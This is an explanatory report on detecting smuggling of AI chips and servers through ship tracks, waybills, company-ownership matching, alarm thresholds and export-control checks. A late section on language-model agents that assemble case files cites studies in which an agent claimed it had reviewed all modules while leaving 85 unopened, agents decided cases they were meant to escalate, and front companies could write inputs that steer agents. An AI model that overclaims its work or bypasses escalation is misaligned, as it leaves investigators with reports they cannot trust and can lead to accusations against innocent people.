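Some crews leave the transmitter on and broadcast a false position. A long gap in transmissions draws attention from insurers and ports, so a plausible false track may be safer for the crew than no track.

Raymaker and colleagues looked for impossible movements in the signals of more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. Their program predicts each ship's next position from its speed and heading. It flags any position that is more than 5 kilometers from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots or is on land. It records an incident only if at least 70 percent of the positions in a 30-minute period are flagged.

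Most of these ships were probably victims of armed forces that jam satellite navigation, which blocks the signal, or spoof it, which makes receivers calculate a false position. The program checks other ships nearby to tell whether a false position comes from outside interference or from the ship itself. If many ships' reported positions jump at the same time and in the same direction, the cause is almost certainly outside them. If only one ship's position jumps, its crew may be faking it or its equipment may be faulty.

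The search found 31 zones where groups of ships reported impossible movements. Raymaker and colleagues consider the evidence for spoofing strong in 22 of them, and independent reports support 13 of those. To check for false alarms, they ran the program on 22 of the world's busiest ports where no spoofing had been reported. It typically flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand.

The effect on innocent traffic is considerable, with between 902 and 2,297 vessels affected in the Black Sea, depending on how strict the test was. One was a cruise ship, the *Astoria Grande*, which appeared to sail in circles off Sochi. Ships off Gaza seemed to jump to an airport in Jordan. An oil tanker that appeared to circle like the *Astoria Grande* would be rated as suspicious by the model used by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, because the circles would add to its apparent detour.

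Jamming also creates gaps, because a receiver that has lost its signal has no position to broadcast. This weakens the evidence from Russia's western ports. In *Watching Trade from Space*, the difference between radar and AIS grew most at an oil terminal in the Kerch Strait, beside Crimea. Raymaker and colleagues found that the Crimean coast was one of the places with the most false positions. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues found more suspicious gaps around Novorossiysk after 2022. Sanctions evasion probably explains much of this, but an analyst who treats every gap there as deliberate will accuse honest crews. It will also be hard to tell crews that fake their positions there from victims of interference.

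Deliberate faking is easier to recognize where other ships report normal positions. The tanker *Hyperion*, which several governments sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, reported positions on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route sent normal ones. Raymaker and colleagues count between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably faking their positions. Because this range is so wide, the method is better for finding cases to investigate than for measuring how common faking is.

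### Why servers are different

A tanker carries one kind of cargo, sinks visibly as it loads and can take on Iranian crude at only a few terminals. None of this is true of a ship carrying servers. The 100 AI servers in the earlier example would weigh roughly 13 tonnes. By the formula above, they would lower a container ship 400 meters long and 60 meters wide by about 0.6 millimeters, far less than the 10-centimeter steps in which AIS gives draft. The ship's track would show that it called at a Malaysian port, as many container ships do every day, but not which of its thousands of containers held the servers.

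Flying all 100 servers also costs only about $130,000, which is little compared with what they are worth. If each of the 800 chips could earn $2 an hour in rent, every day of delay would lose $38,400, so a flight that saved four days would pay for itself. The mislabeled servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were at an airport.

Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and altitude through ADS-B, the aviation counterpart of AIS, and flight-tracking websites publish the data. Many airlines let anyone look up an air waybill number to see the shipment's flights and dates, so an analyst can check whether those flights took place. This would expose an invented journey, but not mislabeled cargo on a real flight. Much air freight travels in the holds of passenger planes, so there may be no unusual flight to notice.

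The waybill's contents are more useful than the route. When the airline's waybill for a consolidated load names only forwarders, investigators can look for the buyer and seller on the "house" waybills that a forwarder issues for each customer.

Some governments receive these details before takeoff. Before cargo is loaded onto a flight to the United States, the carrier or forwarder must send the US government the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, a description of the goods, the number of pieces and the weight. The program is designed to find bombs, and the EU has a similar one. These filings go to the country where the plane will land, so the United States receives none for a flight from Taiwan to Malaysia. If the servers then fly on to Shanghai, any advance filing goes to Chinese customs, which has little reason to enforce American export controls.

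Malaysia could compare its records of arriving and departing cargo. If 100 crates weighing 13 tonnes arrived from Taipei as servers, and a week later 100 crates of the same weight left for Hong Kong as electric components, the two records would probably describe the same goods. A program would score possible pairs by weight, number of pieces and date, much as Paolo and colleagues score ships by position and length. This method does not seem to have been tested publicly, unlike the radar method, so its error rate is unknown. A smuggler could evade it by repacking the servers into smaller lots or trucking them to Singapore.

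Public statistics can help estimate how many servers a country receives. The US Census Bureau publishes the value and weight of imports by air for each product code. Suppose air imports under 8471.50, the code that covers both AI servers and gaming PCs, averaged $2,000 per kilogram in some month. If AI servers cost $3,000 per kilogram and gaming PCs about $130, AI servers would make up 65 percent of the weight and 98 percent of the value. Ordinary servers, whose prices per kilogram fall in between, would make the calculation less exact. An analyst repeating it for Malaysia would need Malaysian figures that separate air from sea freight. Much of the UN's oil data seems to lack the same detail.

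## Finding the owners behind trading companies

A house waybill may name the company buying a shipment, but the name is of little use if someone set up that company last month and holds its shares for another person. Investigators therefore look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Much of this work is matching names, because the same firm may have a Chinese name in a university's purchase contract, an English name on a Vietnamese customs entry and a slightly different English name in a company registry.

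### Deciding whether two records name the same company

Entity resolution means deciding whether records with different names or addresses refer to the same person or company. Suppose an analyst wants to match 10,000 suppliers in Chinese purchase contracts with 50,000 recipients in Southeast Asian export records. One contract names 深圳市明远达科技有限公司 (an invented company), with an address in Chinese. An export record names "MINGYUANDA TECH (SHENZHEN) CO., LTD", with what looks like the same address in English.

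A program first standardizes the records. It removes 有限公司 and "CO., LTD", which both mean "limited company", and turns 科技 and "TECH" into "technology". It moves the city to a separate field and transliterates the three remaining characters, 明远达, as "mingyuanda", so the core names now match.

Comparing every supplier with every recipient would take 500 million comparisons, so the program compares only records from the same city, a method called blocking. If 500 of the suppliers and 2,000 of the recipients are in Shenzhen, it makes 1 million comparisons there. Blocking misses companies that moved to another city between the two records, so analysts often run a second search that groups records by another field, such as phone number.

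The program then scores each pair. The standard method comes from two statisticians, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. Each field gets a weight:

weight if the field agrees = log₂(m ÷ u)

weight if it differs = log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

Here m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same company, and u is the probability that it agrees when they don't. With plausible values, the invented pair scores as follows.

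| Field | m | u | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core name in Latin letters | 0.90 | 0.001 | Agrees | +9.8 |
| Street address | 0.60 | 0.002 | Agrees | +8.2 |
| Phone number | 0.70 | 0.0005 | Differs | −1.7 |

The total is 16.3, so these results are about 81,000 (2 to the power of 16.3) times as likely for a true match as for a false one. The city adds nothing to the total because every record in the block has the same city.

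Whether to link the records also depends on how rare true matches are. If 100 of the 1 million pairs are true matches, the odds before any comparison were about 1 to 10,000. The comparisons raise them to about 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. If the street addresses had differed, the probability would be about 1 percent, even though the names agree. Fellegi and Sunter proposed linking pairs above one cutoff, rejecting pairs below another and having a person check those in between. A person checking this pair could look for the 18-character registration number that China gives each company.

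Adding the weights assumes that the fields agree or differ independently. Sister companies break that assumption, because they often share an office and part of a name.

Chinese company names are also hard to match. 明远达 and 铭源达 are different names, but both become "mingyuanda" in Latin letters, so a match after transliteration is weaker evidence than a match in the original characters. Other companies choose English names that sound nothing like their Chinese ones. AEOW/INPACT (2025), an investigative group, found in export data six shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth $642,060, and followed one trail through Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies. The Suzhou company's Chinese name, 易德龙, transliterates as "Yidelong", and an unrelated chip designer in Taiwan is also called Etron.

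Language models can help because they often recognize such aliases. In *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2025), Ralph Peeters, Aaron Steiner and Christian Bizer found that the best models, given few or no training examples, did about as well as older models trained on thousands. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 90 percent on several tests. The tests used product listings and academic publications, though, not company records. Newer models may do better.

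Test sets also contain a much higher share of true matches than real searches do. A program that wrongly linked one in 10,000 of the false pairs in Shenzhen would create about 100 wrong links. Even if it found all 100 true matches, about half of its links would be wrong.

### From matched records to a graph

After matching the records, the analyst builds a graph in which each company, person and address is a point, and lines show shareholdings, directorships, registered addresses and shipments. The analyst can then trace ownership from a buyer up to its parent company, and goods from that buyer to its customers.

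A new company with very large orders stands out in such a graph. Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, is under investigation in Singapore and the United States over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. *What is Megaspeed?* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million. But its liabilities also rose to nearly $3 billion, and its auditors gave their most favorable opinion, as The Business Times reported in Chinese. New data center companies often grow quickly using other people's money, so it is more useful to find out who funded Megaspeed than how fast it grew.

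Records of pledged assets can help answer that. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* describes a 2024 agreement in which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged computer equipment to a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. The pledge was still active in November 2026. A graph built only from shareholdings would omit this relationship, because the pledge does not make Alibaba an owner of Megaspeed.

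Shared addresses and officers are easier to misread. The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* describes a reporter's visit to the registered office of Swiftdata, Megaspeed's parent. An interior design firm had occupied the unit for more than four years, and its co-founder said he did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed. The same person is company secretary of all three companies. A program that only counted shared details would connect the design firm to a chip investigation through both its address and its secretary.

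Professional secretaries often serve many unrelated companies, and hundreds of companies may register at one office. The more companies share a detail, the higher its u and the less it should add to the match weight. An unstaffed registered office is still worth asking about, but it isn't grounds for accusing everyone else who uses the address.

A buyer's line of business may also be a poor match for the goods. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* mentions a small whisky importer, Agencia Comercial Spirits, that turned to AI in 2025 and has since committed to data center deals worth up to $598 million. Companies do change business, and Megaspeed began as part of a gaming group. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing declared use with line of business as low in effectiveness, because a sophisticated buyer can set up a front company with a plausible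 business.

They rate fuller customer checks, including ownership research on automated platforms, as medium. These ratings are based on their judgment, not on tests. A proper test would need a large set of companies known to be fronts, which hardly exists for AI chips. Researchers could measure the benefit of a network in the customs data from three countries used to test GraphFC, and it helped a lot in only one.

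### "Covert Compute"

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to describe purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through third countries, and the hidden ownership of Megaspeed.

**University purchases.** Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 1, 2025 and January 15, 2026, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). They paid 11,942,350 renminbi (about $1.7 million), or roughly $30,000 per chip. The chips were often a small part of large orders for many products. Regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products handled many of the sales.

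In one awarded contract, a state research institute called CAICT bought four A100 chips from Unigroup Guoxin, an obscure supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Matching the supplier to corporate records showed that it was a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a known state-linked technology group.

Some of C4ADS's examples are weaker than others. Shanghai Maritime University's tender for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards had not yet been awarded, so it shows only what the university wanted to buy. An entry for Minzu University lists a facial recognition server without naming the chip inside. The contracts also don't establish when the chips entered China. Nvidia could lawfully sell A100s there until October 2022 and A800s until late 2023, so some of these chips may have arrived before those sales were banned.

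Reuters found a later purchase that is hard to explain as old stock, because Nvidia released the H200 chip after the controls began. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University recorded buying two H200s for 874,700 yuan from a little-known Chinese supplier, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The university has been on BIS's Entity List since 2001. Foreign organizations on the list need a license for US technology, and BIS normally denies those licenses. A Chinese company might have imported the chips with a license and resold them, but the university still needed its own license.

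Other researchers have searched similar records on a larger scale. In 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traces a network of 374 companies using more than 3,800 military and government records. If even one in twenty of those companies had been linked by mistake, about 19 would not belong in the network.

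The Wire China compared Nvidia's published list of partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 of the Chinese partners had won bids to supply organizations on the Entity List. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, so a match is only a reason to ask what the supplier sold.

**Shipments through third countries.** C4ADS traced $13.4 million of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China in 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, dominated the imports. Profit New accounted for $8.7 million, about 65 percent of the total, on a single day in March 2025. Much of the value in the "consistent pattern" that C4ADS describes therefore comes from one company's imports on that day.

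Some chips traveled from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has chip-testing plants, and then to Hong Kong. Testing would explain the trip to Vietnam, but not the one to Hong Kong. C4ADS counted products based on Nvidia's AD102 processor, which is used in both restricted data center cards and a gaming card that Nvidia designed for legal sale in China. An analyst would need the exact model to tell whether a product was restricted.

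Megaspeed was called 7Road International when it belonged to 7Road Holdings, a Chinese gaming company. In March 2023 it changed its name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited, which Thairath describes as a British Virgin Islands company controlled by the businesswoman Huang Le. That November, Swiftdata, a company only about a month old, bought Megaspeed.

C4ADS considers the ultimate ownership unresolved and says that the owners "may have ties" to China. Thairath identifies Swiftdata's owner as a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Both can be right, because a person can hold shares for someone else's benefit.

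Huang Le's formal role at Megaspeed ended in November 2023, but a conference identified her as the company's chairwoman in 2025. She is also a director of a Hong Kong company that bought transceivers, the parts that connect servers to a network, from Megaspeed's Indonesian business. C4ADS therefore believes she may still be in charge. The trade record connects her to Megaspeed after the shares were transferred, but this evidence is circumstantial, since a former executive may buy from her old company. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reports that corporate records also connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment, though a past investor may have no control today.

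C4ADS reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware described this hardware as chips that had moved to China, but ownership records cannot establish how much of it left the region. Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

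C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips, because it searched only about six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. The total is very likely higher, but the 56 chips and 50 shipments are not a strict minimum for recent smuggling, because some of the chips may have reached China before the controls took effect and some of the cards may have been legal.

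### When a listed company owns half

Ownership research matters more if the law treats a subsidiary like its parent. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted such a rule, the Affiliates Rule, but has since suspended it. Under the rule, restrictions on listed companies automatically extend to any company they own at least 50 percent of, directly or indirectly, alone or together (BIS, 2025).

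If one listed company owns 30 percent of a trader and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers the trader, because together they own more than half. The rule also covers chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, both are covered, even though the listed company's share of B's profits is only a quarter. A program can apply the rule by marking every company in which listed companies together own at least half, then treating the marked companies as listed and repeating the search until it finds no new companies.

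Ownership percentages are often missing, so the rule also requires a license when an exporter knows that a customer has a listed owner but cannot determine its share, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. This does not help when the exporter does not know that the customer has a listed owner.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, 2025, after a trade agreement with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through January 10, 2027. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) notes that the trade agreement now runs to the same date. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule will return when the suspension expires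 unless BIS acts again. Until then, a listing does not automatically cover the listed company's subsidiaries.

Megaspeed may become an early example of how the Affiliates Rule applies. Tom's Hardware's *Banned Nvidia Blackwell AI racks surface in China* reports that the United States has put the company on a trade blacklist. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five countries outside Singapore. If the blacklist is the Entity List, the rule would cover any subsidiaries that BIS had not listed by name.

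Some licenses depend on ownership even during the suspension. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule that extended licensing to Malaysia also controls chips for data centers that provide significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is in China.

A local address is not enough to show who owns a company. Tom's Hardware, citing CBS News, reports that RiCloud AI, a Californian Nvidia customer, belongs to a group based in Shenzhen. Another Californian company, Airvres, was called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, until the United States blacklisted Inspur-related firms in 2023. It reportedly exported at least $5.6 billion of chips to two companies in Malaysia, one of them Megaspeed. A search for "Inspur" would miss Airvres unless it also covered former names.

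### What registries fail to reveal

A nominee holds shares or a directorship on someone else's behalf, often lawfully. If a registry lists only the nominee, the analyst can match every record correctly and still stop at the wrong person. Singapore keeps a register of the people who control companies but shares it only with public authorities. The British Virgin Islands does not normally publish shareholders' names, so a company there can leave a gap in otherwise public ownership records.

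Registries also vary in how much they check. For years, Britain's Companies House accepted filings without confirming who had sent them. It began requiring identity checks for directors and controllers in November 2025. The checks make it harder to register invented people, but a real person can still pose as the owner. Singapore no longer requires companies to keep their registered offices open to the public for three hours each working day. The Business Times reports that this requirement ended on October 20, 2026, about three weeks before the reporter visited Swiftdata's address.

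In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of beneficial owners to everyone, because it held that such broad access interfered too much with privacy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands were among the countries that quickly closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and civil society groups that work on money laundering, and member states had until July 2026 to apply those provisions. A researcher who suspects only a breach of American chip controls may find it harder to qualify.

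The United States began collecting beneficial owners' names from most small companies in 2024, for use by law enforcement and some banks. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, and foreign companies that register there no longer have to name American owners. A chip buyer incorporated in California therefore does not have to report a foreign owner to the federal register.

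Chinese records are becoming harder to access too. Some commercial databases of Chinese companies have restricted foreign users since about 2022. The procurement notices that C4ADS and Reuters used are still partly public, but the institutions that buy the chips decide what to publish. If a university omits the chip's model from a notice, a search for "H200" will miss that notice.

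## Combining sources and setting the alarm threshold

Customs scores, ship tracks and ownership graphs produce lists of suspects, and someone has to decide which suspects warrant a phone call or a visit. When violations are rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Combining tests can remove most of these, but only if the tests don't raise the same false alarms.

### One test, then two

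Suppose a million shipments leave a region in a year and smugglers divert 1,000 of them. A test flags 80 percent of the diverted shipments and 1 percent of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 800 diverted shipments and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Only 800 of the 10,790 alarms are for diverted shipments, a precision of about 7 percent.

If inspectors add a second test with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first test's, and investigate only the shipments that both tests flag, they will investigate 640 diverted shipments and about 100 legitimate ones. Precision rises to between 86 and 87 percent, but 360 diverted shipments escape instead of 200. Investigating every shipment that either test flags would catch 960 of the 1,000 diverted shipments, but with almost 20,000 false alarms.

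Bayes' rule gives the same results and makes it easy to add further evidence:

odds after a result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is its chance for a diverted shipment divided by its chance for a legitimate one. For an alarm here it is 0.80 ÷ 0.01 = 80. The odds of diversion start at 1 to 999. One alarm raises them to 80 to 999 (7.4 percent), and a second raises them to 6,400 to 999 (86.5 percent). A clean result has a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.2, so an alarm followed by a clean result leaves a 1.6 percent probability of diversion. The weights that analysts use to match company names are logarithms of the same kind of ratio, so analysts add them instead of multiplying.

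The starting odds matter as much as the tests. If analysts had good reason to think that smugglers diverted 1 in 100 servers on a particular route, a single alarm there would mean a 45 percent chance of diversion. A gap between two countries' trade totals can justify higher starting odds for the whole route, though it can't identify a shipment.

### When one invoice feeds two records

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. Suppose the first test checks customs entries and the second checks air waybills. A phone importer forges an invoice that describes the phones as "plastic parts" to save tax. The false description appears in both the customs entry and the waybill, so both tests flag the shipment even though nobody is diverting AI chips. The second alarm adds no evidence because it has the same cause as the first.

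The table shows how the invented example changes if some false alarms share a cause like this. It assumes that the tests still catch diverted shipments independently.

| Share of each test's false alarms that the other repeats for the same reason | Real alarms from both tests | False alarms from both tests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 100 | 86% |
| A tenth | 640 | 1,080 | 37% |
| Half | 640 | 5,020 | 11% |
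| All | 640 | 9,990 | 6% |

Even a small overlap removes much of the benefit. In the last row, the second test makes the results worse because it discards 160 real alarms and no false ones.

A chip smuggler's forged invoice creates the opposite problem, since both records may look normal. If the tests were independent, two clean results would reduce the chance of diversion from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 24,000. If both records copy the same forgery, the chance stays near 1 in 5,000 after the first clean result, because the second adds no information. An analyst who counted the records as separate evidence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about five.

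A better second source is one the seller doesn't write, such as the airline's scale readings, a company registry or the serial numbers on the racks. An agency can also measure how often the two tests raise false alarms on the same shipment by running both on shipments that inspectors have already cleared. Independent tests with these error rates would both flag about 10 of every 100,000 such shipments. If both flag the same 100, the analyst should give the second alarm much less weight.

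### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors give a score, and the agency decides how high it must be before anyone acts. If staff were unlimited, the agency should investigate whenever the expected cost of ignoring a shipment exceeded the expected cost of bothering an honest trader:

p × M > (1 − p) × A, which means p > A ÷ (A + M)

Here p is the probability of diversion, M is the cost of a miss and A is the cost of a false alarm. In the earlier example of 100 servers, each day of delay cost $38,400 in lost rent, so a five-day hold plus the inspectors' time might cost $200,000. If the government values stopping the diversion at $4 million, a tenth of what the chips are worth, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 5 percent. One alarm would be enough to justify a hold, because it puts the probability of diversion at 7.4 percent.

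Staff are limited, though, so in practice an agency ranks the alarms and works down the list until its investigators can't take on more cases. The threshold is wherever they stop. The formula still shows whether the cases below that point would have been worth pursuing with more staff.

A treaty inspectorate has reasons to be more cautious before accusing a state. A false accusation could lead the accused state to leave the treaty and make other members doubt the inspectors' later findings. If the inspectorate considers a false accusation nine times as harmful as a miss, its threshold is 90 percent, and even two independent alarms in the invented example would fall short. It also judges many states repeatedly. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate and 100 honest members, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one in a given year is 63 percent.

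A miss could also be far more serious for a treaty than for a customs service, which is a reason to set a lower threshold. The solution is to use different thresholds for different actions. The OPCW can write to states about every discrepancy above its limits, because a letter takes little effort and isn't an accusation. An export-control agency can likewise set a low threshold for requesting an invoice and a much higher one for a seizure or prosecution.

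### What BIS can follow up

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm where exported goods are and how the buyer uses them. According to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*, it carried out this work in 73 countries, and all but 54 of the checks took place after shipment. The checks covered every kind of product BIS controls, so only some involved chips.

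Suppose BIS could use all 1,840 checks on the invented shipments. If it chose at random from the first test's 10,790 alarms, it would visit about 136 diverted shipments. If it checked the 740 double alarms first and then shipments that only one test had flagged, it would visit about 657. Sorting the alarms this way would achieve nearly as much as making five times as many random visits, provided that the tests were independent and inspectors recognized a diversion when they saw one.

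BIS is also asking for many more people. The figures for its enforcement unit in 2026 and 2027 come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony by the agency's head. The enforcement budget for 2025 comes from Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. For the whole agency, the 2025 figure comes from New Kerala's *US Warns of AI Chip Smuggling Fueling China's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), and the later figures come from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

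| Fiscal year | Whole agency | Enforcement unit | Enforcement positions | Enforcement officials overseas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $191 million | $87 million | – | – |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027 (requested) | $450 million | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

The 25 overseas officials may include posts that BIS had not yet filled. New Kerala reported that a member of Congress said at a February 2026 hearing that only 11 officers were doing checks abroad.

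Kessler told Congress that his officials already have "more cases and leads than they can handle". A detector that only added alarms would lengthen the queue. The first test's alarms alone would amount to 36 cases a year for each position in the current enforcement unit. According to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, the 2027 request also includes 57 analysts for the office that selects end-use checks. They might improve the sorting of leads more than additional agents would.

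### How often the checks find a problem

BIS has mostly sorted shipping records by hand. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Specialists searched millions of shipping records with manual queries and spreadsheets. One specialist looked at transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Their case system could not merge data from different sources or suggest shipments to check.

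Of the 676 checks, 544 were favorable, 38 were unfavorable and 94 were "unverified", meaning the officer could not complete the check. Only 5.6 percent found signs of a violation, but BIS argued that the checks were effective because almost 20 percent had a non-favorable result. An unverified result can be suspicious, as when a company has no premises in Hong Kong, but it can also mean that nobody cooperated. The precision of this manual selection was therefore probably between 6 and 20 percent. Without a comparable set of randomly chosen checks, it is hard to tell how much better than chance that is.

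The State Department's checks on arms exports may find problems more often. Sandler, Travis and Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that just under a third of the cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavorable. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the State Department's checks concern weapons and some take place before the government grants a license.

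The auditors also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush. That is a fair objection to a quota, but BIS can't choose a sensible threshold without some estimate of what additional checks would find.

No agency appears to have published the share of AI-generated leads that led to a confirmed export violation. The most often quoted number is a 2022 forecast by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that modest investments in technology could make BIS analysts 5 to 10 times as productive, according to Focus Technica's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say*. Productivity here means how much work analysts complete, and a faster analyst with the same false-alarm rate also produces more false leads.

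Measuring the yield would take years anyway. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia and Belarus during the audited period, and only seven had closed. The auditors note that a case generally takes four or five years.

### Language-model agents that assemble case files

Investigators spend much of their time collecting records after an alarm. A language-model agent can do part of this work by searching, reading the results, deciding what to search next and finally writing a report. For a suspicious server shipment, it might look up the buyer's directors, find earlier waybills and compare them with Chinese procurement notices. Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler version in which companies upload their licenses, invoices and end-use statements to a BIS platform and a language model compares the parties, quantities and destinations.

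No measured error rate for such agents on customs or export-control cases seems to be public for 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from other fields.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports a test of document checking on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. On average, 76 percent of the model's checks needed no human review, because they were either correct or obviously wrong. A person would still have to review roughly eight fields per application.

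Tracing stolen cryptocurrency is more like following a chip through resellers. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a few known transfers from each of 24 real cases and let them search 5.05 million records. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 80.8 percent of the transfers that the agent reported belonged to the case. Its searches brought up 84.7 percent of the relevant transfers, but its reports may have included fewer, because the agent could leave out a transfer it had seen. Because every case was a known crime, the test could not measure how often an agent would build a case against an innocent person.

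*LODESTONE* (2026), a system that investigates cyberattacks, was given that test in 22 investigations where there had been no attack. Of its 44 reports, 15 (34 percent) described an attack anyway. General-purpose agents did so in 36 to 86 percent of theirs. If an agent reviewing the first test's 10,790 alarms performed like LODESTONE and also confirmed every real diversion, it would write up 800 real cases and about 3,400 false ones. Precision would rise from 7 to 19 percent, much less than a second independent test would achieve, and each remaining false alarm would come with a persuasive report.

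Missing evidence is another common source of error. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) simulated compliance checks in which some data providers did not respond. The program should have passed those cases to a person, but it decided 55.1 percent of them anyway. A review layer reduced this to 6.5 percent, though the simulation assumed that the layer would detect 85 percent of errors. An agent that cannot see into a closed ownership register could make the same mistake and treat finding no suspicious owner as a sign of innocence.

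The agent may also fail to report how little it read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a software review in which the agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. An investigator therefore needs the log of what the agent opened as well as its summary.

Smugglers can also influence what an agent reads, because a front company writes its own website, invoices and end-use statement. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a similar situation in lawsuits, where the opposing side writes part of a legal agent's input. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an agent that searches the web for bad news about a person and computes a risk score (*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*). They tested it on politicians, people on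 watchlists and people under sanctions, and compared them with names that had no such record. A director whom smugglers hired last month would probably look like someone in the comparison group.

An agency also needs calibrated scores to apply the threshold formula. If scores are calibrated, about 70 percent of the cases scored at 70 percent, for example, turn out to be violations. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigations and found none that reported calibration or the cost of each decision. BIS could begin to measure both by running an agent on its completed end-use checks, with the results hidden from the agent. BIS would first have to find the files, because the auditors found that 111 of the 157 checks they reviewed lacked supporting records in the case system.

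## Balancing a declared chip inventory against recorded flows

An end-use check tests what one buyer did with one purchase. To test a state's declaration of every AI chip it holds, inspectors would have to add up years of purchases, subtract sales and losses, and compare the result with a count of the chips. Nuclear inspectors have done this kind of accounting for decades. For chips, its accuracy depends heavily on whether import records list serial numbers or only dollar values.

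### The balance and where its figures come from

The inventory balance for a state is:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

unexplained difference = expected stock − counted stock

If the difference is positive, inspectors have found fewer chips than the records predict. Smugglers may have taken chips out of the country, or the state may be keeping some in an undeclared building. A negative difference suggests unrecorded imports or production. Unrecorded additions and removals can also cancel out. If smugglers take 6,000 chips out and bring 6,000 others in, a balance without serial numbers will show no difference.

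| Term | Best source | Substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | An earlier count at every data center and warehouse | Manufacturers' past sales | Chips hidden before the first count |
| Production | Factory records | Outside estimates of output | The state may control the factories |
| Imports | Sellers' shipping lists with serial numbers | Customs values divided by an average price | Smuggled goods; codes that include ordinary computers |
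| Exports | Shipping lists with serial numbers | Partner countries' import records | False descriptions |
| Retirements | Serial numbers read from the scrapped chips | An assumed failure rate | Owners may sell chips they report as scrapped |
| Counted stock | Inspectors' readings of serial numbers | The owners' own inventories | Undeclared sites; chips in transit |

The same balance works for a single company, such as the cloud firm Megaspeed.

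An error in the declared opening stock of chips is hard to find later. In its first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Chemical analysis of samples taken by inspectors suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. Chips carry no comparable trace of how many others a state bought, so inspectors would have to rely on manufacturers' old sales records.

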